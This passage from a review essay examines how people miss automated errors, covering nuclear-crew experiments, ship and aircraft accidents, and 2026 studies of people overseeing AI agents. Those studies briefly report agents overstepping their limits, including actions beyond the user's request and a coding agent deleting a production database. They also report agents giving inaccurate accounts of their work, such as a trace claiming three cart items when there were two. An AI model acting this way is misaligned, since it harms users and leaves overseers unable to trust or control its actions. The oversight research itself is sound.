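Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference in performance, and a rough calculation supports this. If the same eight crews work in two conditions, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of each crew's difference between the conditions. A much smaller drop in performance could matter in a control room and still go undetected.

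Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They considered it poor practice to calculate statistical power after the fact from the observed results, but conceded that power may have been low for response time and task performance. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which raised the power to 0.94 by their calculation. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (*p* = .78) or task performance (*p* = .70).

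This is the best evidence for their position, and Endsley's later criticism of the sample size did not address it. It makes a large negative effect in this task less likely. But power is the chance of detecting an effect of an assumed size, so even a power of 0.94 does not rule out smaller effects.

Endsley also questioned the design because all four variants involved a stuck relief valve, so crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first. She thought a checklist with no competing tasks was less likely to put people out of the loop, and that a clear display might have protected them. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had more than one task, since problems accumulated in parallel. They also said that crews had not simply learned the answer, because some never found the block-valve solution and others applied it late or inconsistently. They had randomised the order of conditions,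 which prevents a systematic bias from practice, but with eight crews some imbalance may remain.

Loft, who worked on the submarine experiment, proposed in 2024 that both sides use Bayesian statistics, which can measure the evidence that there is no effect. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. On the scale Loft cites, a factor above 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. He suggested applying the method to both existing and new studies of experts.

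A Bayesian analysis would not have provided strong evidence of no difference in the original comparison. By a common approximation, the Bayes factor in favour of no difference between two conditions can't exceed the square root of the number of crews that worked in both. With eight crews, the limit is 2.8, even if the two averages are identical. Strong evidence would require more than 100 crews. The extended data set might provide stronger evidence, but Jamieson and Skraaning were wary of the method because its results depend on prior assumptions, which can be subjective.

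### The operators' complaints

Loft thought the operators' complaints deserved more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning gave them, as did Wickens and colleagues. Loft argued that experts manage their workload by changing how they work, so they may perform steadily while sensing that they have little capacity left. Their ratings could then be an early sign of trouble that would appear only under heavier demands.

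Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the ratings might reflect unfamiliar software, a dislike of automation or what the operators thought the experimenters wanted. Any of these is possible. Unlike students with a few hours' training, licensed operators had years of manual practice to compare with the new system, so some of their discomfort may have come from the change itself. The complaints are good evidence that operators found the highly automated procedures hard to work with, but they don't show that the operators would have missed a failure.

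### How far student results carry over

The two sides also interpret the lumberjack effect differently. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction, which a well-run experiment can contradict. Endsley treats it as a statement about probabilities, with the harm depending on other tasks, the display and training. Her version fits the mixed results better but is less useful to designers, who would need to know how large the harm is in their own setting. They can't learn this from the meta-analysis because it pooled ranks. Johnson (2025) still describes the research as showing clear trade-offs.

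It can also be hard to say what counts as more automation in a real plant. For a 1998 experiment at Halden, specialists had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from the number of automatic devices involved, how long they were active and how much operators did by hand. They could get almost any classification by changing the formula. Several airlines had a similar problem, according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. They had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots, then dropped them because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that don't form a single scale.

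Professionals could be better than students at handling failures because they know how the plant or the traffic should behave, work in crews, and have often seen equipment fail. These advantages should help most with diagnosis and recovery. They should help less when an action appears complete and operators have no reason to check it, because operators can't apply their expertise to evidence they don't examine. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey likewise found complacency among both experts and novices.

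The experiments with professionals are not yet conclusive. Among those in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 comparison, only the air traffic experiment and the French procedure experiment have an entry for performance after failure. Both entries are zero, but there was a trend in the predicted direction behind one, and the other comes mostly from engineers working alone. The extended Halden data are evidence against a large, general harm from more automation in nuclear work, but they have little bearing on silent, completed errors of the kind that students missed in the submarine task.

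The student results are therefore a reasonable guide to what can go wrong for professionals, but not to how often it will happen or how many seconds of delay it will cause. A designer would be unwise to assume that licensed operators will catch a wrong action just because Halden's crews coped with a stuck valve, or to expect the same delay in a control room as was measured in students.

A more relevant test was under way at Halden in 2024. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes simulator experiments, planned to run until 2026, that are meant to show how automation failures affect individual operators and which interventions help. In these experiments, the automation hides process failures, pursues its own goals without information about them, or works against another automatic system.

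## Accidents and incidents in which automated actions went unnoticed

Accident investigations show how professionals at work respond to a failure nobody told them to expect. Recorders often let investigators time events to the second, and survivors can explain what they thought was happening. In the accidents described here, automation steered a ship, cut an aircraft's thrust, pushed an aircraft's nose down and drove a car, all without requiring anyone's approval. The people in charge either noticed too late or noticed the effect without finding the cause.

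People noticed the automated actions late because there was no signal where they were working, because nobody was watching the signal, or because they saw a signal and misread it. One accident could involve all three causes.

### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a satellite receiver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

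At 12:52, the connection to the receiver's antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions and stopped correcting for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west.

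The receiver chirped for one second, then displayed SOL and DR in small letters for the rest of the voyage to show that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the watch officer sat, and the installer had not connected it to an external alarm. The map on the console showed the ship on its track.

The officers knew what the letters meant, but they had come to rely on a loud autopilot alarm that usually sounded when satellite reception was poor. The alarm went off when the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same speed and compass data, so they agreed and the alarm could not sound.

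Every hour, the officers copied the receiver's coordinates onto a paper chart, apparently without taking in the letters on the same small display. Students in the spacecraft experiments similarly opened the right readings but missed what they showed. The hourly positions matched the map because both came from the same receiver.

A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and could have exposed the error. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, they should have been about 14 miles apart at 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

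As the ship neared land on the evening of 10 June, there was more and more evidence that it was in the wrong place.

| Time | What the crew could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar target where the chief officer expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | He took it for that buoy, though it was probably one that marked a wreck |
| 19:20 | The target passing, hidden by glare from the sun | He did not confirm what it was, and told the captain ten minutes later that they had passed the buoy |
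| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then several high red lights, reported by the lookouts | The second officer, now on watch, acknowledged the reports and did nothing more |
| 21:45 | No sign of the next buoy | He told the captain he had seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead, reported by a lookout | He acknowledged the report and did nothing more |
| 22:20 | The ship veering sharply | He took over the steering, and the captain ran to the bridge |
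| 22:25 | The island of Nantucket less than 10 miles away, on a radar the captain had just switched on | The ship ran aground before the helmsman could turn it |

The failure had lasted about 33.5 hours. The ship's sudden movement finally prompted someone to check its position, and the captain realised only after the grounding that the satellite position was wrong. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

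For most of the voyage, an officer at the console had no sign of the failure. In the last few hours, the officers had signs that the ship was off course but trusted the display instead. The second officer said he had reported seeing a buoy he had not seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and thought the radar might have failed to pick it up. A shallow-water alarm could have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at the setting used in port, which effectively turned it off.

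### An aircraft that lost speed on the approach

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam with 135 people on board. The autopilot controlled the flight path and an autothrottle controlled the engines. One of the two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, gave a false reading of −8 feet. The altimeter did not flag the reading as an error, so the autothrottle kept using it. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) gives a detailed timeline.

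Shortly before 10:24:24, the crew selected a descent mode. That selection, the extended flaps and a height reading of −8 feet together met the conditions for the autothrottle's landing mode, which normally starts below 27 feet. The autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, and RETARD appeared on both pilots' displays.

Idle thrust looked normal at that point because air traffic control had lined the aircraft up so close to the runway that it was above the normal descent path and had to lose both height and speed. According to the Dutch Safety Board, this hid the mode change.

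At 10:24:36, the safety pilot, a third pilot who was there to observe, remarked that a radio altimeter had failed, and the captain agreed. However, they did not know that the fault affected the engines, because neither their manuals nor their training explained the connection.

The aircraft reached the descent path at 10:24:46 and then needed more thrust, but the engines stayed at idle. The autopilot raised the nose to keep the aircraft on the path, which slowed it further. At 10:25:23, the speed fell below the 144 knots that the crew had selected. When it reached 126 knots, the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash. The crew were finishing a late landing checklist, and the safety pilot was passing a message to the cabin.

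At 10:25:47, the stick shaker vibrated the control columns to warn that the aircraft was about to stall. This alerted the crew roughly a minute and a half after the thrust had gone to idle and 24 seconds after the speed had dropped below the selected value. Either interval could count as the detection time. The longer one exaggerates how long the crew overlooked plain evidence, because for part of it only the word RETARD distinguished a failure from a normal descent.

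The first officer responded at once by pushing the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. The pilots switched off the autothrottle and selected full thrust nine seconds after the warning began, but by then the aircraft had stalled too low to recover. The crash killed nine people, including all three pilots.

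Asking the pilots to approve idle thrust might not have helped. They wanted idle thrust when the autothrottle made the change, so they would probably have agreed. It became a problem only when the aircraft reached the descent path and the engines stayed at idle. Someone would still have had to watch the speed after that, or notice that the approach was not ready to continue. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon the approach because they had not finished the checklist by 1,000 feet. Doing so could have saved the aircraft even if nobody had noticed what the autothrottle was doing.

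### Counting on pilots to respond in the 737 MAX

Boeing had considered the altimeter problem in 2004, after two flights in which the autothrottle went into its landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, it concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in. Boeing made a similar judgement about MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system.

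In the MAX's safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counteract it with the normal controls. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS moves) and switch off its electric motor. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB traced these assumptions to requirements and guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In the guidance, the FAA assumed that a pilot regaining control after a failure would take "immediate action" to reduce heavy forces on the controls.

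Indonesian investigators reported that Boeing had wrongly assumed crews would deal correctly with malfunctions within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The FAA guidance quoted by the NTSB does not give a response time in seconds. Boeing did not classify an MCAS malfunction as hazardous or catastrophic, which would have required a more rigorous analysis.

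Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop without the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the fault would also produce. They had one problem to respond to, whereas an airline crew would first have to work out which of several problems to deal with.

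Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker activated as the nose lifted for take-off, and the pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the automated system MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots raised it with electric switches on the control wheels, but about five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed it down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few of these actions. The crash killed all 189 people on board.

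These pilots clearly noticed what the aircraft was doing, and a miss rate based on how often they corrected it would be very low. But they did not identify the problem as a runaway stabiliser or switch off the motor.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same false reading. After countering several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was making them automatically, and the captain switched off the motor. When he switched it on again, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor back off and the crew flew to Jakarta with manual trim. Switching the motor on again let him test the cause, which the pilots of flight 610 never did.

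On 10 March 2019, MCAS moved the stabilizer of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 for nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about three seconds after the movement ended. He therefore responded about 12 seconds after the movement began, four times as long as Boeing had reportedly assumed it would take to deal with the malfunction. He may have been pulling back on the control column before then, so he may have noticed sooner. After a second movement, the crew discussed the switches for the stabilizer motor and apparently turned it off.

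The aircraft was still out of balance, and the pilots had to keep pulling to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the motor moved again in response to the pilots' switches, which suggests that someone had turned it back on. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died, although the crew had found the right procedure within two activations. A safety assessment that assumes detection leads to recovery can be wrong even when the pilots detect the problem.

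Three seconds is also short compared with the 1968 simulator study, in which pilots took more than twice as long on average to notice a slow drift. MCAS had a stronger effect on the controls and might have been easier to feel, but the MAX crews also faced several alarms at once. Justifying the three-second assumption would require evidence from pilots who faced all the warnings without knowing which failure was coming.

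### The test car in Tempe

Uber also relied on a person as the last safeguard when it tested automated cars on public roads. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

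The operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards her phone for most of that time. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car's software had given her no useful warning. Uber had designed it to leave hard emergency braking to the operator.

An operator who was watching the road would probably have had time to brake or steer, since the average driver in Mole and colleagues' experiment caught most of the steering errors in less than 5.6 seconds. But those drivers expected failures, whereas the Tempe operator had to keep watching a car that usually drove itself. She was also alone, although Uber had put two people in each test car until a few months before the crash.

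### Why the delays lasted

The table lists stages of the same accident in separate rows because the reason for a delay changed as events unfolded. Sorting whole accidents by cause would hide these changes.

| Stage | Main cause of delay | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* in the open ocean | No signal at the console, and letters on the receiver that nobody took in | About 30 hours |
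| *Royal Majesty* near land | Buoy misread, and lookouts' reports not followed up | About three and a half hours |
| Flight 1951 descending to the approach path | Idle thrust misread as normal | Less than 40 seconds |
| Flight 1951 below its selected speed | Speed that nobody was watching | 24 seconds |
| Lion Air flight 610 | Nose-down movements noticed but not traced to their cause | Until the crash |
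| Tempe test car | Road that the operator was not watching | About 4.6 seconds |

In some of these cases, the person was in a poor position to detect the failure. The watch officer on the *Royal Majesty* would have had to leave the console and read small letters in another room to learn that the position was only an estimate. The MAX pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS, so the pilots could feel what it did but had no reason to suspect that it existed. The Lion Air aircraft also could not display the message that its angle sensors disagreed.

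The ship and aircraft accidents were systemic failures that began with bad data. The crews could have detected them from their effects without knowing the data was bad. But the effects were gradual on the ship, briefly looked normal on flight 1951, and came with several other alarms on the MAX.

The automation on the aircraft also undid the pilots' corrections. On flight 1951, the autothrottle closed the thrust levers after the first officer had opened them, and MCAS resumed a few seconds after pilots stopped countering it. Because one correction was not enough, the pilots had to identify the system responsible and disconnect it. This need for extra diagnosis is a drawback of implemented actions that the submarine experiment did not measure.

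### Failures that leave no record

Accident reports can't provide a miss rate, because nobody counts the failures that people catch in time. After the Amsterdam crash, the Dutch Safety Board found that the same aircraft had experienced similar altimeter problems on two flights in the previous two days. It also learned of four similar flights after the accident. All six landed safely after the crews disconnected the autothrottle, in most cases along with one or both autopilots.

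One in seven is not a reliable estimate of how often crews miss this failure. The Board looked at the earlier flights because the aircraft crashed, and it heard about the later ones after the accident had drawn attention to the problem. Flight data from several airlines showed several times as many false altimeter readings as pilots had reported. Turkish Airlines crews filed 550 safety reports in 2008 and mentioned no radio altimeter problems in any of them. Pilots who saw a reading go wrong and then return to normal often had nothing to show a mechanic and did not report it.

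The later flights give some support to the idea that the steep descent hid the failure on flight 1951. All four aircraft were already on the normal descent path and ready to land, so an unexpected drop in thrust should have been easier to recognise. But four flights discovered after a well-known crash are a poor sample, and their crews may have known what to look for.

Even when a crew catches a failure, the record can be misleading. The Lion Air pilots who switched off the stabiliser motor reported some of the warnings after landing, but did not mention the stick shaker or the switches. The next crew therefore got little help from their success, and the maintenance log did not show how serious the failure had been.

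Recorders also can't show whether anyone noticed what was on a display. The word RETARD appeared in front of the two pilots at the controls of flight 1951, but all three pilots aboard died, so nobody can say whether they overlooked it or read it and thought it was normal. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* survived, but they had reasons to describe their watchkeeping favourably, and the chief officer's account of checking the Loran-C is hard to reconcile with the ship's position.

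Knowing the outcome makes the warning signs seem clearer than they were. Officers on watch see many lights that mean nothing, but a reader who knows that the *Royal Majesty* was heading for a shoal sees every red light as a warning. Almost two hours before the grounding, a fishing boat had called a cruise ship by radio and given a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was. The NTSB allowed for hindsight here and thought it reasonable that he had not responded. It was much less forgiving about the lights and the missing buoy, and rightly so, because he could have checked the ship's position in a moment. The NTSB's MAX report, by contrast, examined the certification assumptions and did not analyse the pilots' actions, as chairman Robert Sumwalt pointed out.

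These accidents also can't show whether people would have noticed sooner if the automation had only recommended its actions, because in all of them it acted by itself. When a person follows bad advice from automation, investigators may record the result as human error, which makes such cases harder to find.

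## Studies of people supervising AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in people who use AI for medical diagnosis and other decisions, which gives some reason to expect the older findings to apply to agents too.

The two main studies from 2026 show how often people miss errors in work that an agent has already done. Neither study had a group whose agent only made recommendations, so neither tests whether implementation makes errors harder to notice. Many agents can either propose a change or make it, depending on their settings, so a researcher could test this by giving two groups the same agent with the same error and varying only whether it acted. Accident records don't allow this comparison.

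### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants told the agent what they wanted, and it edited the file directly. They could then read and change the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run a set of automatic checks. They could hand over the code only after it passed these checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality.

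Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed the checks for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. A silent defect passed the checks but broke a stated requirement. For example, one function had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Anyone who tried it with a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance instead of zero.

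Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39 per cent). They noticed four others but failed to fix them, and missed the remaining 39 (55 per cent). The table shows how far they got with each defect.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks that did not reveal the defect | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
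| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Very few participants skipped checking. More often, they reran the example they already had or asked the agent to check its own code. Students in the spacecraft experiments could click on the readings they needed, but participants here who didn't spot the mistake in the code had to think of a test that would expose it. For 34 of the 39 missed defects, they never ran such a test. In the other five cases, they had the evidence in front of them but didn't take it in, as had happened with some of the students.

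Participants rated their confidence that the finished code met every requirement on a five-point scale. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they gave a rating of 4 or 5. Average confidence was about 4.05 for unresolved defects and 4.25 for resolved ones, so these participants' confidence was a very weak indicator of whether a defect remained in the code.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative. Sixteen people resolved only one of the two silent defects, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

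Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they left one unresolved. Part of the difference must be repair time, since only people who had found a defect could repair it. The figures therefore don't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped the others resolve theirs. Participants who resolved a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62 per cent against 43 per cent), perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong with it. Eye tracking did not reliably distinguish successful from unsuccessful reviews.

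Programming skill seemed to help people resolve silent defects. Self-described beginners resolved 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People may become used to delegating to agents without getting better at judging the agents' work.

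### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

After participants saw, between the two rounds, how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They recognised more of the defects but were no more likely to go beyond the required checks. This fits older findings that experiencing a failure improves detection, although practice with the tasks may also have helped.

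A failed check had a less clear effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came in the task right after the failed check, but 1 of 11 (9.1 per cent) when one correct task came between. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = .046), but the first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six.

Dissanayake and colleagues cautiously suggested that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time, but that doesn't fully explain the results. Participants resolved 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the failed check in a round. If their extra care had worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39 per cent, but it fell to 9 per cent. Perhaps a correct result straight after a failure is especially reassuring, or perhaps these six people just did badly. The students Manzey and colleagues tested kept checking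 thoroughly long after an early failure, so there is little reason yet to assume that caution always fades this fast.

The overall miss rate may also be higher or lower than it would be at work. Two thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, which should have made participants suspicious. But one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial verification tasks.

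### Answers from an agent that uses a browser

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that can use a web browser. The agent produces a trace, a step-by-step record of its actions with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

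In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could follow the trace, edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. Among completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders and five of ten lists of tuna recipes were wrong. In the hardest task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve answers were wrong.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The trace also misled the participant with the wrong pizza order, who read that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, though there were only two. The study had no group without a trace, so it can't show whether the trace helped.

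Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways of summarising the trace. Participants saw a finished answer with one of the summaries and judged whether the answer was correct. They could also say that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

| Display | What it contained | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
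|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written summary linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

For wrong answers, these percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. People also took longer with the specification, which could explain some of its advantage.

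When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. It often was, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page. People did worst with the flowchart, possibly because it shows the plan clearly but leaves out much of what happened at each step.

### Faster reviews, but the same errors missed

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace, so clicking a requirement or an assumption showed the relevant screenshot and text. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary trace for four and the new interface for the other four, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

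The researchers reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses them in standard deviations. Participants who recognised a wrong answer did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271 (*g* = −0.65). Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 per cent (*g* = 0.18). Participants who missed an error were more confident in their judgement with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale (*g* = 0.85).

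The small gain in accuracy did not come from catching more errors. The number of people who gave each kind of answer can be worked out from the reported averages:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

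The miss rate was 46 per cent with both interfaces, and the improvement came entirely from two fewer false alarms. With so few judgements, the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. The gain in speed is also uncertain, because its 95 per cent interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. The interval for confidence (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes zero.

The checklist might explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account of what it had done, so if the agent wrongly claimed in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. A participant who compared the checklist with the trace would find that they agreed, but only because they had the same source, like the chart and the map on the *Royal Majesty*.

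Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review completed tasks that contained errors. Participants detected the errors better when they had a graph of the agent's workflow. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor result for the flowchart, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the flowchart with other summaries, whereas Wu and colleagues compared having the graph with not having it. Reviews in Wu and colleagues' study succeeded mainly when people cross-checked several sources of evidence, and some errors were impossible to identify from the final output alone.

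### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

A person can stop an agent while it is still working, but studies of finished answers don't cover this period. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined it with 22 participants and 16 web tasks. Each task contained a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. Letting a recording run counted as approval and skipping it as disagreement, so the agent's action went ahead unless the participant objected.

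Averaged over the 16 patterns, participants avoided the manipulation 72 per cent of the time when they worked alone and 85 per cent of the time when they supervised the agent. Tang and colleagues' table shows that avoidance was higher under supervision in ten of the 16 tasks, the same in four (100 per cent) and lower in two, although they describe supervision as better in 14. For example, avoidance of harmful default settings rose from 33 to 80 per cent, but avoidance fell from 40 to 25 per cent on pages that forced people to register.

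Participants avoided manipulation better when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone, but they reported seeing no manipulation in 66 per cent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 per cent of tasks done alone. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and this protected them even when they had not seen the manipulation. Operator may also have avoided some manipulations without their help, since the researchers had chosen it as the most resistant of the agents they tested. Because every page was manipulative, the study did not measure how often such cautious supervisors would stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

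Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Similarly, in the air traffic experiment, people who relied on highlighting overlooked unmarked aircraft. The interface also made supervision harder by showing the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

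The study compared supervising an agent with doing the task by hand. It had no condition in which an agent highlighted a product and waited for the participant to click on it. Such an agent might have narrowed attention just as much.

### Agents that ask and agents that act

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to a direct comparison. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, a second had an AI model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules for actions such as spending money or deleting things. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or require the agent to ask first.

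The group with standing rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than the other two groups, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. The standing-rules group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still had to make most decisions themselves. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

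These figures imply that the rules group blocked about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, the automated review about 54 per cent and the people who approved each action about 60 per cent. The six-point gap between individual approval and automated review is smaller than the margins of error on the differences Yan reports, which are about 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Participants in the experiment had to decide whether an action was within the agent's task. None had to find an error in a completed action, so the experiment tests judgements about permission more than detection. In the group with automated review, a model also made some of these judgements, so the result partly depends on how good that model was.

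Other studies vary an agent's freedom to act but focus on different outcomes. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compares how developers work with assistants that suggest code and with agents that do more of the work themselves, and reports on productivity and user experience. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compares an agent that needs approval for every message with one that sends messages by itself. Participants with the fully autonomous agent could only watch, so they could not stop a bad message even if they noticed it.

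A better test would use a task like the one in *Looks Fine to Me*. Half of the participants would see the agent's code as a proposed edit and have to accept it, while the others would find it already in the file. Everyone would then have to hand over the finished work, as in the original study. If an edit already in place discourages people from looking, the second group should miss more defects, as the implementation group did in the submarine experiment. But the handover gives both groups a decision to make before the code has any effect. If that decision matters most, the groups should do about equally well, and the result would be more like that of the spacecraft experiment, where even the most automated aid waited for confirmation.

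### Inspecting finished work

A program or report stays the same while someone reads it, so a person reviewing code can run it again, come back to it later or ask a colleague. The crew of flight 1951, by contrast, had only seconds to notice their falling speed. When someone reviews a program or report, how quickly they find an error matters less than whether it is found before anyone relies on the work.

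This should make an agent's errors easier to catch than an autothrottle's. Yet participants missed about half of them in both of the main 2026 studies. At least in the programming study, lack of time can't be the whole reason, because people who left a defect unresolved thought they had finished and handed over their code after less than six minutes on average.

There is also a case for supervising agents while they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. Wu and colleagues found errors that were invisible in the final output, which supports this argument. But continuous supervision would bring back the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. According to research that Wu and colleagues cite, developers do little live monitoring of coding agents and mostly review the work afterwards.

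Some actions also cause harm before anyone has time to inspect them. In one recent incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

### When it is unclear what counts as an error

The correct answer to a loosely worded request may depend on what the user wanted, unlike a ship's position, which is right or wrong. For example, the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed.

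Other participants changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing the result, or accepted a result they knew was incomplete. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. This case is hard to classify as either a missed failure or a success, because the participant noticed the omission but accepted a result that didn't meet the original request.

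For the later studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose questions with a definite right answer. This makes the miss rate easier to interpret, but the errors were probably easier to recognise than many that people meet in ordinary use. When an agent fills a gap in a request with a plausible guess, the user may not realise there was a choice to make.

### Errors that spread to later steps

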